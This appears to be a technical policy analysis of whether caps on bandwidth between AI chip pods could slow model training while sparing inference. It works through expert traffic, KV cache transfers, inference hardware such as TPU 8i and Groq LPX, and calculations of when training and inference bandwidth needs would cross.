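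The true split is unknown, but an example shows why it matters for a cap. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on a model, half of them on reinforcement learning in INTELLECT-2's proportions. The updates take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the rollouts about 4 × 10²⁵. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved on its H800s, 128 chips would need more than six years for the updates alone. Lucid's pod of 72 newer GPUs is about six times as fast as those 128 chips together, so four or five such pods could finish the updates in three months while at least 20 others generated rollouts. Only the pods doing updates would have to exchange gradients, and their number is close to the number of groups that Miahi and Belilovsky tested. The pretraining half would occupy about 24 pods for the same three months, and all of them would have to exchange gradients.

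### Whether a cap on pretraining would be enough

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a cap that slowed only pretraining would still limit what developers could achieve. INTELLECT-2, for example, started from QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Further training raised its score on the 2024 AIME math competition only from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues thought larger gains would probably require a better base model or better training tasks.

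Pretraining is also improving quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A cap that interrupted this trend would have a real effect, although the models' measured capabilities have not sped up as much.

But developers can get much more capability from a base model they already have. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on the same index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cautions that the test settings varied. SemiAnalysis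 reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base, and that 18 months of its progress came from training after pretraining.

A recent proposal to limit pretraining loss has the same weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Radar Digital reports his concern that limiting only pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be worthwhile but less effective than other ways to slow AI development.

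The effect of a bandwidth cap would therefore depend on its timing. It would be greatest if the cap began when developers needed a new base model to make further progress. If they had just finished one, they might have a year or more of reinforcement learning to do before the cap on pretraining held them back.

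## Why serving large models needs more communication

A bandwidth cap relies on a gap between training and inference, and the gap can also close from the inference side. The proposed caps assume that a pod serving users exchanges little more than text with the outside, at a few bytes per token. Within a serving system, however, the chips move between tens of kilobytes and about ten megabytes for each of those tokens. Operators already send some of this data between servers and racks, and new designs would send more. (Images and video also take more bandwidth than text, as the tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin found, but far less than these internal flows.)

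### Expert traffic

The heaviest flow comes from mixture-of-experts models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the dimensions needed to calculate it. A token passes between the model's layers as a list of 7,168 numbers. There are 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. In each of the other 58, the token goes to eight experts at one byte per number, and each expert returns its result at two bytes per number:

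58 layers × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 10 MB per token

The token itself takes up about two bytes as text, so its expert traffic is about five million times as large.

How much of this traffic leaves a server depends on where the experts are. In prefill, DeepSeek limits each token to four servers, as it does in training, so at most 5 MB per token crosses the network. In decode, DeepSeek uses at least 320 chips in 40 servers, with one expert on each chip. It sends each token over the network separately to nine experts, including a shared one that every token uses, for a total of about 11 MB per token.

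Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that a pod of 72 current chips could process 720,000 tokens per second with a model of this size. At 10 MB per token, the chips would exchange 7.2 TB/s, or 100 GB/s per chip in each direction. The links inside a Vera Rubin rack can carry 15 times as much. If the experts were spread over many racks, the same traffic would use nearly half of each chip's network bandwidth.

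To reduce the data further, DeepSeek tried a number format that would have let the experts return their results in 8 to 10 bits instead of 16 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The format worked well in tests on models with about seven billion weights, but DeepSeek did not adopt it because converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 percent to the overhead on current chips.

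### Expert traffic in training and in prefill

Training also sends tokens to experts in the forward pass, and then sends gradients to the same experts and back in the backward pass. DeepSeek uses the same number formats in both passes, so a training token causes about 20 MB of expert traffic, compared with 10 MB for a token in prefill.

But a training token also takes three times as much calculation. Dividing traffic by calculation gives

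- training: 20 MB ÷ 3 = 6.7 MB per unit of calculation
- prefill: 10 MB ÷ 1 = 10 MB per unit of calculation

where one unit is the calculation for one forward pass. If the chips work equally efficiently in both cases, prefill needs 1.5 times the bandwidth of training. (The factor was three for a boundary halfway up a model's layers, because there the backward pass sends its data in the opposite direction. Here both passes use both directions.)

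Limiting the bandwidth between the chips that run one copy of such a model would therefore slow prefill at least as much as training. Decode usually needs less bandwidth, so the effect on a whole service depends on its mix of prefill and decode.

### The size of the KV cache

Expert traffic stays within one copy of the model. The KV cache has to travel when prefill and decode run on different machines, and its size depends on the model's attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. In every layer, attention stores two lists of numbers per token, called keys and values, for each of several parallel "heads". *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for a single token is

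cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores a key and a value in each of the 8 key-value heads in its 126 layers. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, so at two bytes per number a token takes up 516 kB. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per layer, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. Over 61 layers, also at two bytes per number, this comes to 70 kB per token.

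A 2,000-token prompt arrives as 4 kB of text but becomes about 1 GB of cache in Llama and 140 MB in DeepSeek-V3. At 100,000 tokens, a plausible length for a long document or coding session, the cache reaches 52 GB in Llama and 7 GB in DeepSeek-V3.

### Moving the cache between machines

Large services now run prefill and decode on separate machines as standard practice, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lists Moonshot's serving system Mooncake, NVIDIA's Dynamo and DeepSeek's system as examples.

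The transfer delays the answer unless it overlaps with the calculation. Mooncake sends the cache layer by layer while prefill is still running. The production-tested system in *fabric-lib* (2025) similarly sends each layer's cache as soon as that layer's attention step is complete, and the decode machine starts once it has counted all the expected transfers. One connector for vLLM, a widely used serving program, fetches the cache only after prefill has finished, so the user waits for the whole transfer. Transferring 52 GB takes about a second at 50 GB/s, but would take about seven minutes under Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s.

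Agents increase this communication further. An agent that writes code may call the model hundreds of times in a session, and each call adds a little text to a long history. The prefill machines keep the cache for the earlier text, so they only process the new text. But Mooncake and DeepSeek choose a decode machine for each turn based on how busy the machines are, then send that machine the full cache. With DeepSeek-V3 and a history of 100,000 tokens, a turn that adds 1 kB of text can require sending 7 GB of cache.

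Operators can avoid part of this communication. If a session stays on one decode machine, most of its cache is already there, although in a simulation in *An Optical KV Cache Network*, the cache was still not in memory for 7.6 percent of turns. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes letting the decode machine process the new text of later turns itself, so no transfer is needed.

The basic transfer also runs in only one direction, from prefill to decode, while exchanging gradients requires both. An inspector could use this difference to tell them apart, but not reliably, because some operators keep caches in a separate store that machines both read and write, and reinforcement learning also sends new weights one way.

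### Prefill in another data center

Moving the cache has so far required the fast network of a single data center. *Prefill-as-a-Service* examines whether prefill could run at one site, on chips that calculate quickly, and decode at another, on chips with fast memory. The bandwidth needed is the size of the cache divided by the prefill time. The researchers measured this bandwidth on servers with eight H200s, using prompts of about 32,000 tokens. The last column multiplies their results by nine to represent a pod of 72 H200s running only prefill.

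| Model | Layers with full attention | One server | Pod of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | All | 60 Gb/s | 540 Gb/s |
| Qwen3-235B | All | 33 Gb/s | 300 Gb/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 in 4 | 8.3 Gb/s | 74 Gb/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1 in 6 | 4.7 Gb/s | 42 Gb/s |
| Kimi Linear | 1 in 4 | 3.9 Gb/s | 35 Gb/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 in 8 | 2.6 Gb/s | 23 Gb/s |

The last four are hybrid models. Most of their layers either use only a limited stretch of the preceding text or summarize the earlier text in a fixed-size state, so only the few layers with full attention add to the cache as the text grows. This cuts traffic by roughly a factor of ten, enough to make links between sites practical. For a cluster of 512 H200s, the researchers estimate traffic of 3.8 Tb/s with MiniMax-M2.5 and about 170 Gb/s with Ring-2.5-1T.

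Operators had to keep prefill and decode close together with older models, but they can separate them with more efficient hybrid models. Data then crosses links that previously carried only text, so a more efficient model can increase the traffic between pods. Even Ring-2.5-1T would need 23 times Lucid's cap of 1 Gb/s.

The researchers analyzed one hybrid model with a trillion weights. In their design, a cluster of 32 H200s handles prefill for prompts longer than about 19,400 tokens, which make up half of all requests. A second cluster of 64 H20s handles prefill for the shorter prompts and all decoding. Sending the caches between the clusters uses 13 Gb/s of a 100 Gb/s link. The system would serve 54 percent more requests than a single cluster of 96 H20s, or about 15 percent more at equal cost. These results come from a mathematical model based on measurements of both kinds of chip, not from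 a running service, so they show that the arrangement is feasible but not that operators have adopted it.

### Attention and experts on separate chips

A newer design divides the work within decode. Attention has to read the whole KV cache, so it needs a lot of memory, while the experts need the fastest possible access to their weights. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 inference chips called LPUs, keeps weights in on-chip memory, which is very fast but holds only 500 MB per chip. In one configuration NVIDIA describes, the GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack handle attention and the LPUs handle the experts. The GPUs and LPUs exchange activations at every layer with experts, for every token. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that the LPX was in full production.

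The company doesn't give the resulting traffic, but DeepSeek-V3's dimensions allow an estimate. A token has to go to the LPUs and back only once per layer, because the LPUs can pass it on to the right experts among themselves:

58 layers × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 1.2 MB per token

Two thirds of this, 0.8 MB, is results returning to the GPUs. NVIDIA's example of a premium service gives each user about 400 tokens per second. At that speed, returning one user's results would take 330 MB/s, more than twice Lucid's cap for a whole pod. An agreement could allow for this by treating the two racks as one pod, but larger models will need several LPX racks. One rack has 128 GB of on-chip memory, and DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB at one byte each.

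Other configurations send less data. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes one in which the GPUs do prefill, transfer the KV cache once per turn and leave all of decode to the LPUs. In another, the LPUs run a small model that drafts several tokens ahead. These drafts are only text, and the GPUs check them with the large model.

The table compares the flows for DeepSeek-V3:

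| Data | Size per token | When it crosses a pod boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 bytes | Always |
| KV cache | 70 kB | When prefill and decode run in different pods |
| Activations for experts in one other pod | 1.2 MB | When attention and experts run in different pods |
| All expert traffic | 10 MB | When each expert a token uses is in a different pod |

### Link delay and link bandwidth

Communication time depends on both the volume of data and latency, the delay before a message starts to arrive. Ma and Patterson consider latency more important than bandwidth for decode. The chips have to exchange small messages at every layer before they can continue, and more bandwidth helps little if most of the time passes before the first byte arrives.

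Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, write that interconnect bandwidth sets the upper limit on the speed of a mixture-of-experts model, and they calculate that limit for DeepSeek-V3. They assume that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and that each token goes to nine experts. Sending the tokens out and returning the results over a 50 GB/s network link takes 121 microseconds (μs) per layer. The chips alternate between two such batches, processing one while the other is in transit, so each layer takes at least 242 μs. The model's 61 layers therefore take at least 14.8 milliseconds (ms) per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s links of NVIDIA's GB200 rack, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. Both are ideal figures that ignore link delay, and DeepSeek has not tested the GB200 figure.

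Link delay can be added from another study. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, who work at NVIDIA, assume that one exchange among more than 16 chips takes at least 1.5 μs, however little data it carries. The two exchanges in a layer then take at least 3 μs. The table shows how long the data alone would take:

| Tokens per chip | At 50 GB/s | At 900 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
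| 32 | 121 μs | 6.7 μs |
| 4 | 15 μs | 0.8 μs |

On slow links, bandwidth is the main constraint even with four tokens per chip. On fast links, the delay is a large part of the total time with 32 tokens per chip and most of it with four. Zhao and colleagues start from the network links that DeepSeek used, while Ma and Patterson consider the fastest systems and small batches, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to.

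Davies and colleagues studied how communication delay affects a model without experts. For Llama 3.1 405B, serving a single user with a context of 128,000 tokens, they estimate 80 tokens per second on eight chips and 743 on 128. The 128-chip estimate assumes three exchanges per layer, or 378 per token, which take 0.57 ms of the 1.35 ms spent on each token. If each exchange took 10 μs instead of 1.5 μs, the speed would fall to about 220 tokens per second. That is still almost three times the speed on eight chips, so operators have good reason to spread a model across many chips even when the links between them have longer delays.

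Their model leaves out link bandwidth. When chips combine their results by passing partial sums, each exchange moves about 65 kB per token in and out of every chip. Serving a single user takes less than 20 GB/s per chip in each direction, a small fraction of what current links provide. But if the 128 chips serve many users and generate 16,000 tokens per second in total, each chip needs about 400 GB/s, nearly all the link bandwidth of an H100. Bandwidth therefore determines how many users the chips can serve at once, while the speed of one user's answer depends mostly on delay.

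### Controls that limit only bandwidth

A moderate limit on the speed of a chip's links would therefore barely affect some kinds of inference. An operator could still give a few users fast answers, because the chips would exchange only small messages. But the limit would reduce the total number of tokens that each chip can produce. At about 11 MB per token, a 50 GB/s link can carry the expert traffic of at most about 4,500 tokens per second per chip, however the operator groups the users. The limit would mainly make inference more expensive, especially for services that handle long prompts, since prefill needs more bandwidth than decode.

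This gives some support to the original idea behind bandwidth limits, but only for decode in small batches. Most operators prefer large batches because each read of the weights from memory then serves more users.

A control that adds delay would slow serving more than training, which is the opposite of what regulators want. Training can hide delay by calculating while data is in transit, as DeepSeek's DualPipe does within a copy of the model and Streaming DiLoCo does between copies. Decoding can't hide it in the same way, because it can't start on the next token until it has finished the previous one. If monitoring equipment between the chips of one Llama copy added 1 ms to each of the 378 exchanges needed per token, each token would take more than a third of a second longer.

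If a pod holds a complete copy of the model, the same equipment at its boundary would add a millisecond or two to the whole request, which no user would notice. If attention and experts are in different racks, each token makes 58 round trips between them, so a delay of 1 ms in each direction would add 116 ms per token and limit each user to fewer than nine tokens per second. Regulators would have to specify how much delay the equipment may add as well as how much data it lets through.

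### Hardware built for inference

Chip makers now design whole systems around this communication. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or a TPU (Google's AI chip) solely for language model inference. Three months later, Google announced separate chips, the TPU 8t for large-scale pretraining and the TPU 8i for inference and reinforcement learning, although each chip can do both.

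The TPU 8t and TPU 8i differ mainly in how Google connects the chips. The TPU 8t uses a three-dimensional torus, a grid that wraps around at the edges and links each chip directly only to its neighbors. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, explain that this suits ordinary training, where traffic runs mostly between neighbors. Traffic between experts is different, since any chip may need to reach any other. In a torus of 1,024 chips, laid out 8 by 8 by 16, the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. The TPU 8i's network, Boardfly, joins chips into groups with direct links between the groups, and its longest route is seven steps. Google says this cuts delay by up to 50 percent for communication-heavy work. According to ServeTheHome's report on Google's talk at the Hot Chips conference, the TPU 8i also combines partial results in the part of the chip that handles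 its links.

Google shortened the delay without reducing bandwidth. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat says the company doubled the TPU 8i's link bandwidth to 19.2 Tb/s for mixture-of-experts models. The TPU 8t's link bandwidth also doubled from the previous generation, so the two chips appear to have about the same link bandwidth. Vahdat still describes the TPU 8t, the training chip, as having more bandwidth inside the pod, but this may refer to the total for its much larger pods.

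| System | Chips in a pod | Links per chip | Memory in a pod | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3 TB/s, both directions | 20.7 TB | Training and inference |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | 256 | 2.5 TB/s, both directions | 128 GB on the chips | Decode |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152, up to 1,024 active | 2.4 TB/s, direction not given | 295 TB | Inference and reinforcement learning |
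| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | Twice the previous generation | 2,000 TB | Pretraining |

Huawei has taken a similar approach with its CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 of its Ascend chips so that each can exchange data directly with any other. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the company runs DeepSeek's models on it, using separate chips for prefill and decode and spreading the experts over many chips.

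Fast links are expensive, and companies would be unlikely to put them in inference chips if they did little for inference. These systems are therefore strong evidence against an export threshold that uses fast links to identify training chips. NVIDIA built the LPU for decode, yet its links are about four times as fast as the 2022 limit of 600 GB/s. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 9,800 would also have exceeded that year's other threshold.

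The evidence is much less informative about bandwidth caps, because nearly all of these links are inside a pod, where a cap doesn't apply. A cap's effect depends on whether pods become large enough to keep the traffic inside, and the hardware mostly helps them do so.

### Smaller caches and larger pods

Smaller caches are one of several developments that reduce inference traffic between pods. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache is 57 times smaller than a conventional one with separate keys and values for every head. Operators can also compress a cache after prefill. *AnchorKV* (2026) shrinks it 20-fold before the transfer, but makes prefill take 12 to 30 percent longer. Its tests used ordinary models with 8 and 24 billion weights, and the saving would probably be smaller for models whose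 caches are already compact. Longer texts counteract all these savings. If the cache per token shrinks tenfold but the average session becomes ten times as long, each full transfer is as large as before.

More memory per chip has a more lasting effect, because a model spread over fewer chips exchanges less data between them. Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way fast memory is stacked in today's AI chips. A stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a current type of fast memory, and could be read just as quickly. Flash wears out when it is rewritten often, so it suits inference, where the weights stay fixed, but could not be used the same way for training, which changes the weights at every step. If the technology reaches the market, inference will fit into smaller pods while training still needs large ones, which would make a cap on interconnect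 bandwidth more effective.

Denser racks help both inference and training. A Vera Rubin rack could hold a model with ten trillion weights at one byte each and still have more than 10 TB left, enough to cache about 150 million tokens in DeepSeek-V3's format. The operator could run prefill, decode and all the experts in one rack and exchange only text with the outside. But a pod well suited to inference can also hold a large training run, which the cap would then not limit. At 12 bytes per weight, a TPU 8i pod would have enough memory for the weights and Adam optimizer values of a model with more than 20 trillion weights.

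Under Lucid's random routing, operators would usually have to either move the cache or recompute it from the text. The text of a 100,000-token session is only about 200 kB. A pod that processes 720,000 tokens per second could rebuild the cache in 0.14 seconds if it did nothing else, whereas moving the 7 GB cache would take nearly a minute under Lucid's cap. But if each turn of an agent's session adds 500 tokens to a history of 100,000, recomputing everything takes about 200 times as much prefill work as keeping the cache. An operator would therefore prefer to keep each session in one pod.

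Operators now send more traffic between servers and racks than inference requires, because the bandwidth is available and the arrangement saves money. If bandwidth were capped, they would move prefill, decode and experts back into the same pod wherever the model fits. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would raise a large service's costs. The 15 percent gain in *Prefill-as-a-Service* is only a rough guide, because its baseline also separated prefill from decode and moved caches freely within one data center.

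## When the bandwidth needs of training and inference would cross

Whether the bandwidth needs of training and inference have crossed depends on what inference sends out of a pod. If only text leaves the pod, training would have to cut its traffic about 93,000-fold to need less bandwidth than inference, and published tests have reached cuts of about 400-fold to 2,200-fold. If the KV cache leaves the pod too, current methods already cut training traffic enough. A bandwidth cap also loses most of its effect long before the needs cross. None of the studies described so far calculates these crossing points, so the results below are original calculations from published figures, and most could be wrong by a factor of several.

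### The slowdown from a cap

A cap slows training when the chips have to wait for data. If full-speed training needs ten times the bandwidth that the cap allows, each exchange takes ten times as long as the calculation it accompanies, and so does the run. A regulator who wants to leave inference alone must set the cap somewhat above what inference needs, and this margin is the headroom:

headroom = cap ÷ bandwidth needed for inference

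slowdown = bandwidth needed for training ÷ cap = traffic ratio ÷ headroom

The 2024 proposal by Scher and Thiergart can be used to check this. They estimated that low-communication training needs 13.1 MB/s and inference needs 85 KB/s, a traffic ratio of 154. Their cap of 125 KB/s leaves inference a headroom of 1.47, so it would slow training by a factor of about 105 (154 ÷ 1.47), which matches their aim of a hundredfold slowdown.

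The formula assumes that the chips keep calculating while data is in transit, which is realistic for the newest methods. In the multi-region test in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the exchange fitted within a single training step, so the chips never had to wait for it. If the chips don't have to stop and the formula's result is below one, the cap has no effect on speed. If they do have to stop for each exchange, the slowdown is the formula's result plus one, a difference that matters only when the slowdown is small.

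A regulator could also set the cap below what inference needs. Both training and inference then slow down, and the slowdown in training is always the slowdown in inference multiplied by the traffic ratio. With a ratio of 10, a cap that slows training a hundredfold also slows inference tenfold.

### Worked cases for a model with 671 billion weights

The cases use the inputs that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for DeepSeek-R1, with a full copy of the model in each pod of 72 chips. Ordinary training needs 134 GB/s in each direction with ten-second steps. Text inference needs at most 1.44 MB/s in its busier direction, at 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token. The last column assumes a cap 50 percent above what inference needs.

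| Training method | What inference sends | Training, each direction | Inference, busier direction | Traffic ratio | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Text | 134 GB/s | 1.44 MB/s | 93,000 | 62,000 |
| Updates every 100 steps | Text | 1.34 GB/s | 1.44 MB/s | 930 | 620 |
| Updates every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | Text | 13.4 MB/s | 1.44 MB/s | 9 | 6 |
| Ordinary | KV cache | 134 GB/s | 51 GB/s | 2.7 | 1.8 |
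| Updates every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | KV cache | 13.4 MB/s | 51 GB/s | 0.0003 | None |

Current hardware has passed 10,000 tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports up to 14,659 on a rack of this size. But prompts and answers were equally long in that test, so about half the tokens would travel in each direction, at about 1.1 MB/s each way. With prompts eight times as long as the answers, SemiAnalysis measured 12,534 tokens per second per chip on the rack's successor, or about 1.6 MB/s of incoming text. The estimate of 1.44 MB/s is therefore still reasonable.

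For ordinary training, Scher and Thiergart's figures give a ratio of 1.5 million, 16 times as high as the 93,000 in the table. Nearly all of the difference comes from the faster inference in the table, because their training estimate of 131 GB/s is almost the same as the table's.

### A cap loses its effect before inversion

A regulator needs a training-to-inference traffic ratio of at least 150 to slow training a hundredfold with 50 percent headroom. The two bandwidth needs cross at a ratio of one. Between these ratios, training still needs more bandwidth than inference, but no cap can slow it a hundredfold without also slowing inference.

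In the example, training reaches the ratio of 150 once developers cut its traffic about 620-fold. Streaming DiLoCo fell short of that, exchanging about 400 times less data than ordinary training, which would leave a ratio of about 230 and a 155-fold slowdown. Covenant-72B's participants sent 2,200 times less data, which would leave a ratio of 42 and only a 28-fold slowdown. But they received only about 115 times less, so a cap on incoming traffic would still slow the same method more than 500-fold. A developer would have to compress traffic well in both directions to escape the hundredfold slowdown, and no large run has yet done so.

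More headroom makes a cap fail sooner. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s is 87 times what text inference needs in this example, so the ratio would have to be at least 8,700 for a hundredfold slowdown. Exchanging updates every 100 steps, without any compression, already brings it down to 930. Lucid's cap would slow that run about elevenfold, and adding the compression would remove the slowdown entirely. (The other restrictions in Lucid's design would still apply.)

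### When the KV cache crosses the boundary

If prefill and decode run in different pods, about 70 kB of cache per token must move between them in DeepSeek-V3's format, according to Zhao and colleagues. A prefill-only pod processing 720,000 tokens per second would send 51 GB/s. Ordinary training needs only 2.7 times as much bandwidth, and any method that exchanges updates every few steps needs less.

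The ratio varies a lot with the design of the model's attention. The measurements in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, scaled up to 72 H200s, allow a comparison with ordinary training at the same ten-second steps:

| Model | Weights | Gradient traffic | Cache traffic, 32,000-token prompts | Traffic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | 46 GB/s | 67 GB/s | 0.7 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | 200 GB/s | 2.9 GB/s | 70 |

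With MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention in every layer, inference can need more bandwidth than even ordinary training. The ratio of training bandwidth to inference bandwidth is a hundred times higher for Ring-2.5-1T, partly because the model is larger and so has a larger gradient, and partly because few of its layers add to the cache. But exchanging updates only every 100 steps would bring its ratio below 1 too, to 0.7.

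Prompt length also shifts the crossing point. Ring's cache traffic falls from 8.2 GB/s with 1,000-token prompts to 1.6 GB/s with 128,000-token prompts, because computation grows faster than the cache as prompts get longer. With updates every 100 steps, the ratio would be about 0.25 for the short prompts and 1.2 for the long ones.

Caches usually travel only from prefill to decode, so a strict limit on a prefill pod's incoming traffic could still slow training. If one pod does both prefill and decode, the ratio returns to its values for text.

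### Links inside the pod

Inside a pod, training and inference already need nearly the same bandwidth. For DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic, the traffic ratio is only about 0.7 in prefill, though it is higher in decode.

SemiAnalysis' tests suggest how slower links would affect inference. It compared the 72-chip GB200 rack with servers that join only eight chips of the same generation by fast links. Beyond those eight, each chip's bandwidth drops from 900 GB/s to 50 GB/s in each direction. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 120 exchanges between experts per token, so the operator had to keep each group of experts within eight chips on the servers but could spread it over 32 on the rack.

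| Speed for each user | Rack, tokens per second per chip | Eight-chip servers | Rack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens per second | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 times |
| 75 tokens per second | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 times |
| 125 tokens per second | 4,130 | 941 | 4.4 times |
| 200 tokens per second | 432 | 332 | 1.3 times |
| 250 tokens per second | 186 | 193 | None |

The smaller fast-link groups reduced the output of slow, high-volume services only slightly, but cut output by more than three quarters at 125 tokens per second per user. The two systems differ in more than their links, so the comparison doesn't isolate the links' effect. Still, a limit on links inside the pod could clearly do serious harm to ordinary chat services, while DeepSeek trained on the slower links of the H800 with only a modest apparent loss.

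Google's newest inference and training chips fit the same pattern. According to Google Cloud, both have twice the link bandwidth of the previous generation, and the training chip also has up to four times the bandwidth to the wider data center network. Both uses need fast links inside the pod, but large training runs also need fast links outside it.

### Conditions for inversion at each boundary

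The thresholds below are for the 671-billion-weight model with ten-second steps, except where the table names another model.

| Boundary | Inversion occurs if | Met at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Between pods that each hold a complete copy, with only text crossing | Training cuts its traffic more than 93,000-fold | No |
| Around a pod that only generates rollouts | New weights arrive at less than 1.7 GB every 20 minutes | Possibly, with small LoRA updates |
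| Between prefill and decode | Training cuts its traffic more than 3-fold, or 70-fold for Ring-2.5-1T | Yes, where operators place the two in different pods |
| Between attention and experts | A pod decodes more than about 160,000 tokens per second | Yes for high-volume services, not necessarily for the fastest ones |
| Between parts of a copy that is too large for one pod | Most of the inference work is prefill | Yes |

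The threshold for rollouts is the amount of data a text-only pod could receive in 20 minutes at 1.44 MB/s, or about 1.7 GB. A full copy of the weights is nearly 800 times that size. Sending only the changed weights would take about 10 GB, assuming the 130-fold saving measured on smaller models. That is six times what the pod could receive in one training step, but only 1.5 times what it could receive if the rollouts may be four steps old.

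The threshold for separating attention from experts is the point where sending back the experts' output, at 0.8 MB per token, takes as much bandwidth as ordinary training. A service that gives each user 400 tokens per second would pass it with about 400 simultaneous users. Here too, operators can avoid the inversion by keeping both parts in one pod.

Splitting a copy of the model between pods is harder to avoid, because the operator must do it if one pod is too small for inference. A cap must therefore allow pods large enough to run the model. The condition in the first row also assumes that every pod can hold the complete training state, which takes far more memory than inference does.

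### The assumptions that matter most

Sarbakysh and Moskvin offer a training step time of ten seconds only as a reasonable order of magnitude. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each step used 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens, and the cluster processed a trillion tokens in 3.7 days. This implies a step time of 20 seconds, which would halve every ratio in the worked cases.

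The step time also depends on the number of pods. A GB200 rack can perform about 162,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves a third of that, and each token takes the 250 billion operations that Zhao and colleagues give, a rack can train on about 216,000 tokens per second. Splitting DeepSeek's batch among 29 racks would give ten-second steps, and using 440 racks, or about 32,000 chips, would shorten them to 0.7 seconds. Each rack would then need 15 times the bandwidth, and the ratio for compressed updates every 100 steps would rise from 9 to about 140.

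A large, fast run is therefore harder to fit under a cap than a small, slow one. The developer could restore ten-second steps by giving each rack more text, but this would require batches of nearly a billion tokens. DiLoCo handles large batches better than ordinary training does, although the evidence comes from much smaller models.

**Pod memory.** DeepSeek stored the main copy of the weights and the gradients at 32 bits, and the two numbers Adam keeps for each weight at 16 bits each. With an 8-bit working copy of the weights, the training state takes 13 bytes per weight, or 8.7 TB for the whole model. A GB200 rack has 13.8 TB of memory, so it can hold the training state of a model with about one trillion weights, not counting activations.

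A model with twice as many weights as DeepSeek-V3 would need 17.4 TB of memory for training but only 1.3 TB for inference at 8 bits. In training, it would have to span two GB200 racks. If it had the same layer width as DeepSeek-V3 and used as many weights per token, the activations passing between its two halves would take about 6 GB/s in each direction. Exchanging updates less often would not reduce this traffic. Training would need about 4,300 times as much bandwidth as text inference, or about 1,100 times as much if the developer could compress activations fourfold.

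The same training state would fit in one Vera Rubin rack, which has 20.7 TB of memory. Only compressed updates would then have to cross the boundary, and the ratio would fall to about 19 at the same inference speed. A 50 percent increase in memory would cut the ratio nearly 60-fold for a model of this size. Rahman likewise treats memory as the most important constraint on distributed training.

**Lost training efficiency.** The slowdown formula measures how long the calculations take, not how much the model learns from them. Rahman estimates that infrequent exchanges waste roughly 2 to 10 percent of the computation and that 150-fold compression (relative to 32-bit numbers) wastes about 1 percent. Dividing the run among many groups usually wastes much more, leaving 15 to 90 percent of the computation's value in the runs Rahman modeled.

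Dividing the slowdown by the share of the computation that remains useful accounts for this loss. If a quarter remains, the sixfold slowdown for compressed updates becomes 25-fold. Even a run that fits entirely under the cap would take four times as long, so the cap would still slow training after inversion. The efficiency estimates are the least certain part of the calculation, because Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion weights and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more groups.

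**Inference traffic.** Operators can compress text to reduce the bandwidth that inference needs. Scher and Thiergart expect that a token could take less than one bit instead of the two bytes assumed here. At one bit, the ratio for compressed updates every 100 steps would rise from 9 to about 150, enough for a hundredfold slowdown with 50 percent headroom. The regulator would have to lower the cap to match, and operators would have the extra work of compressing the text.

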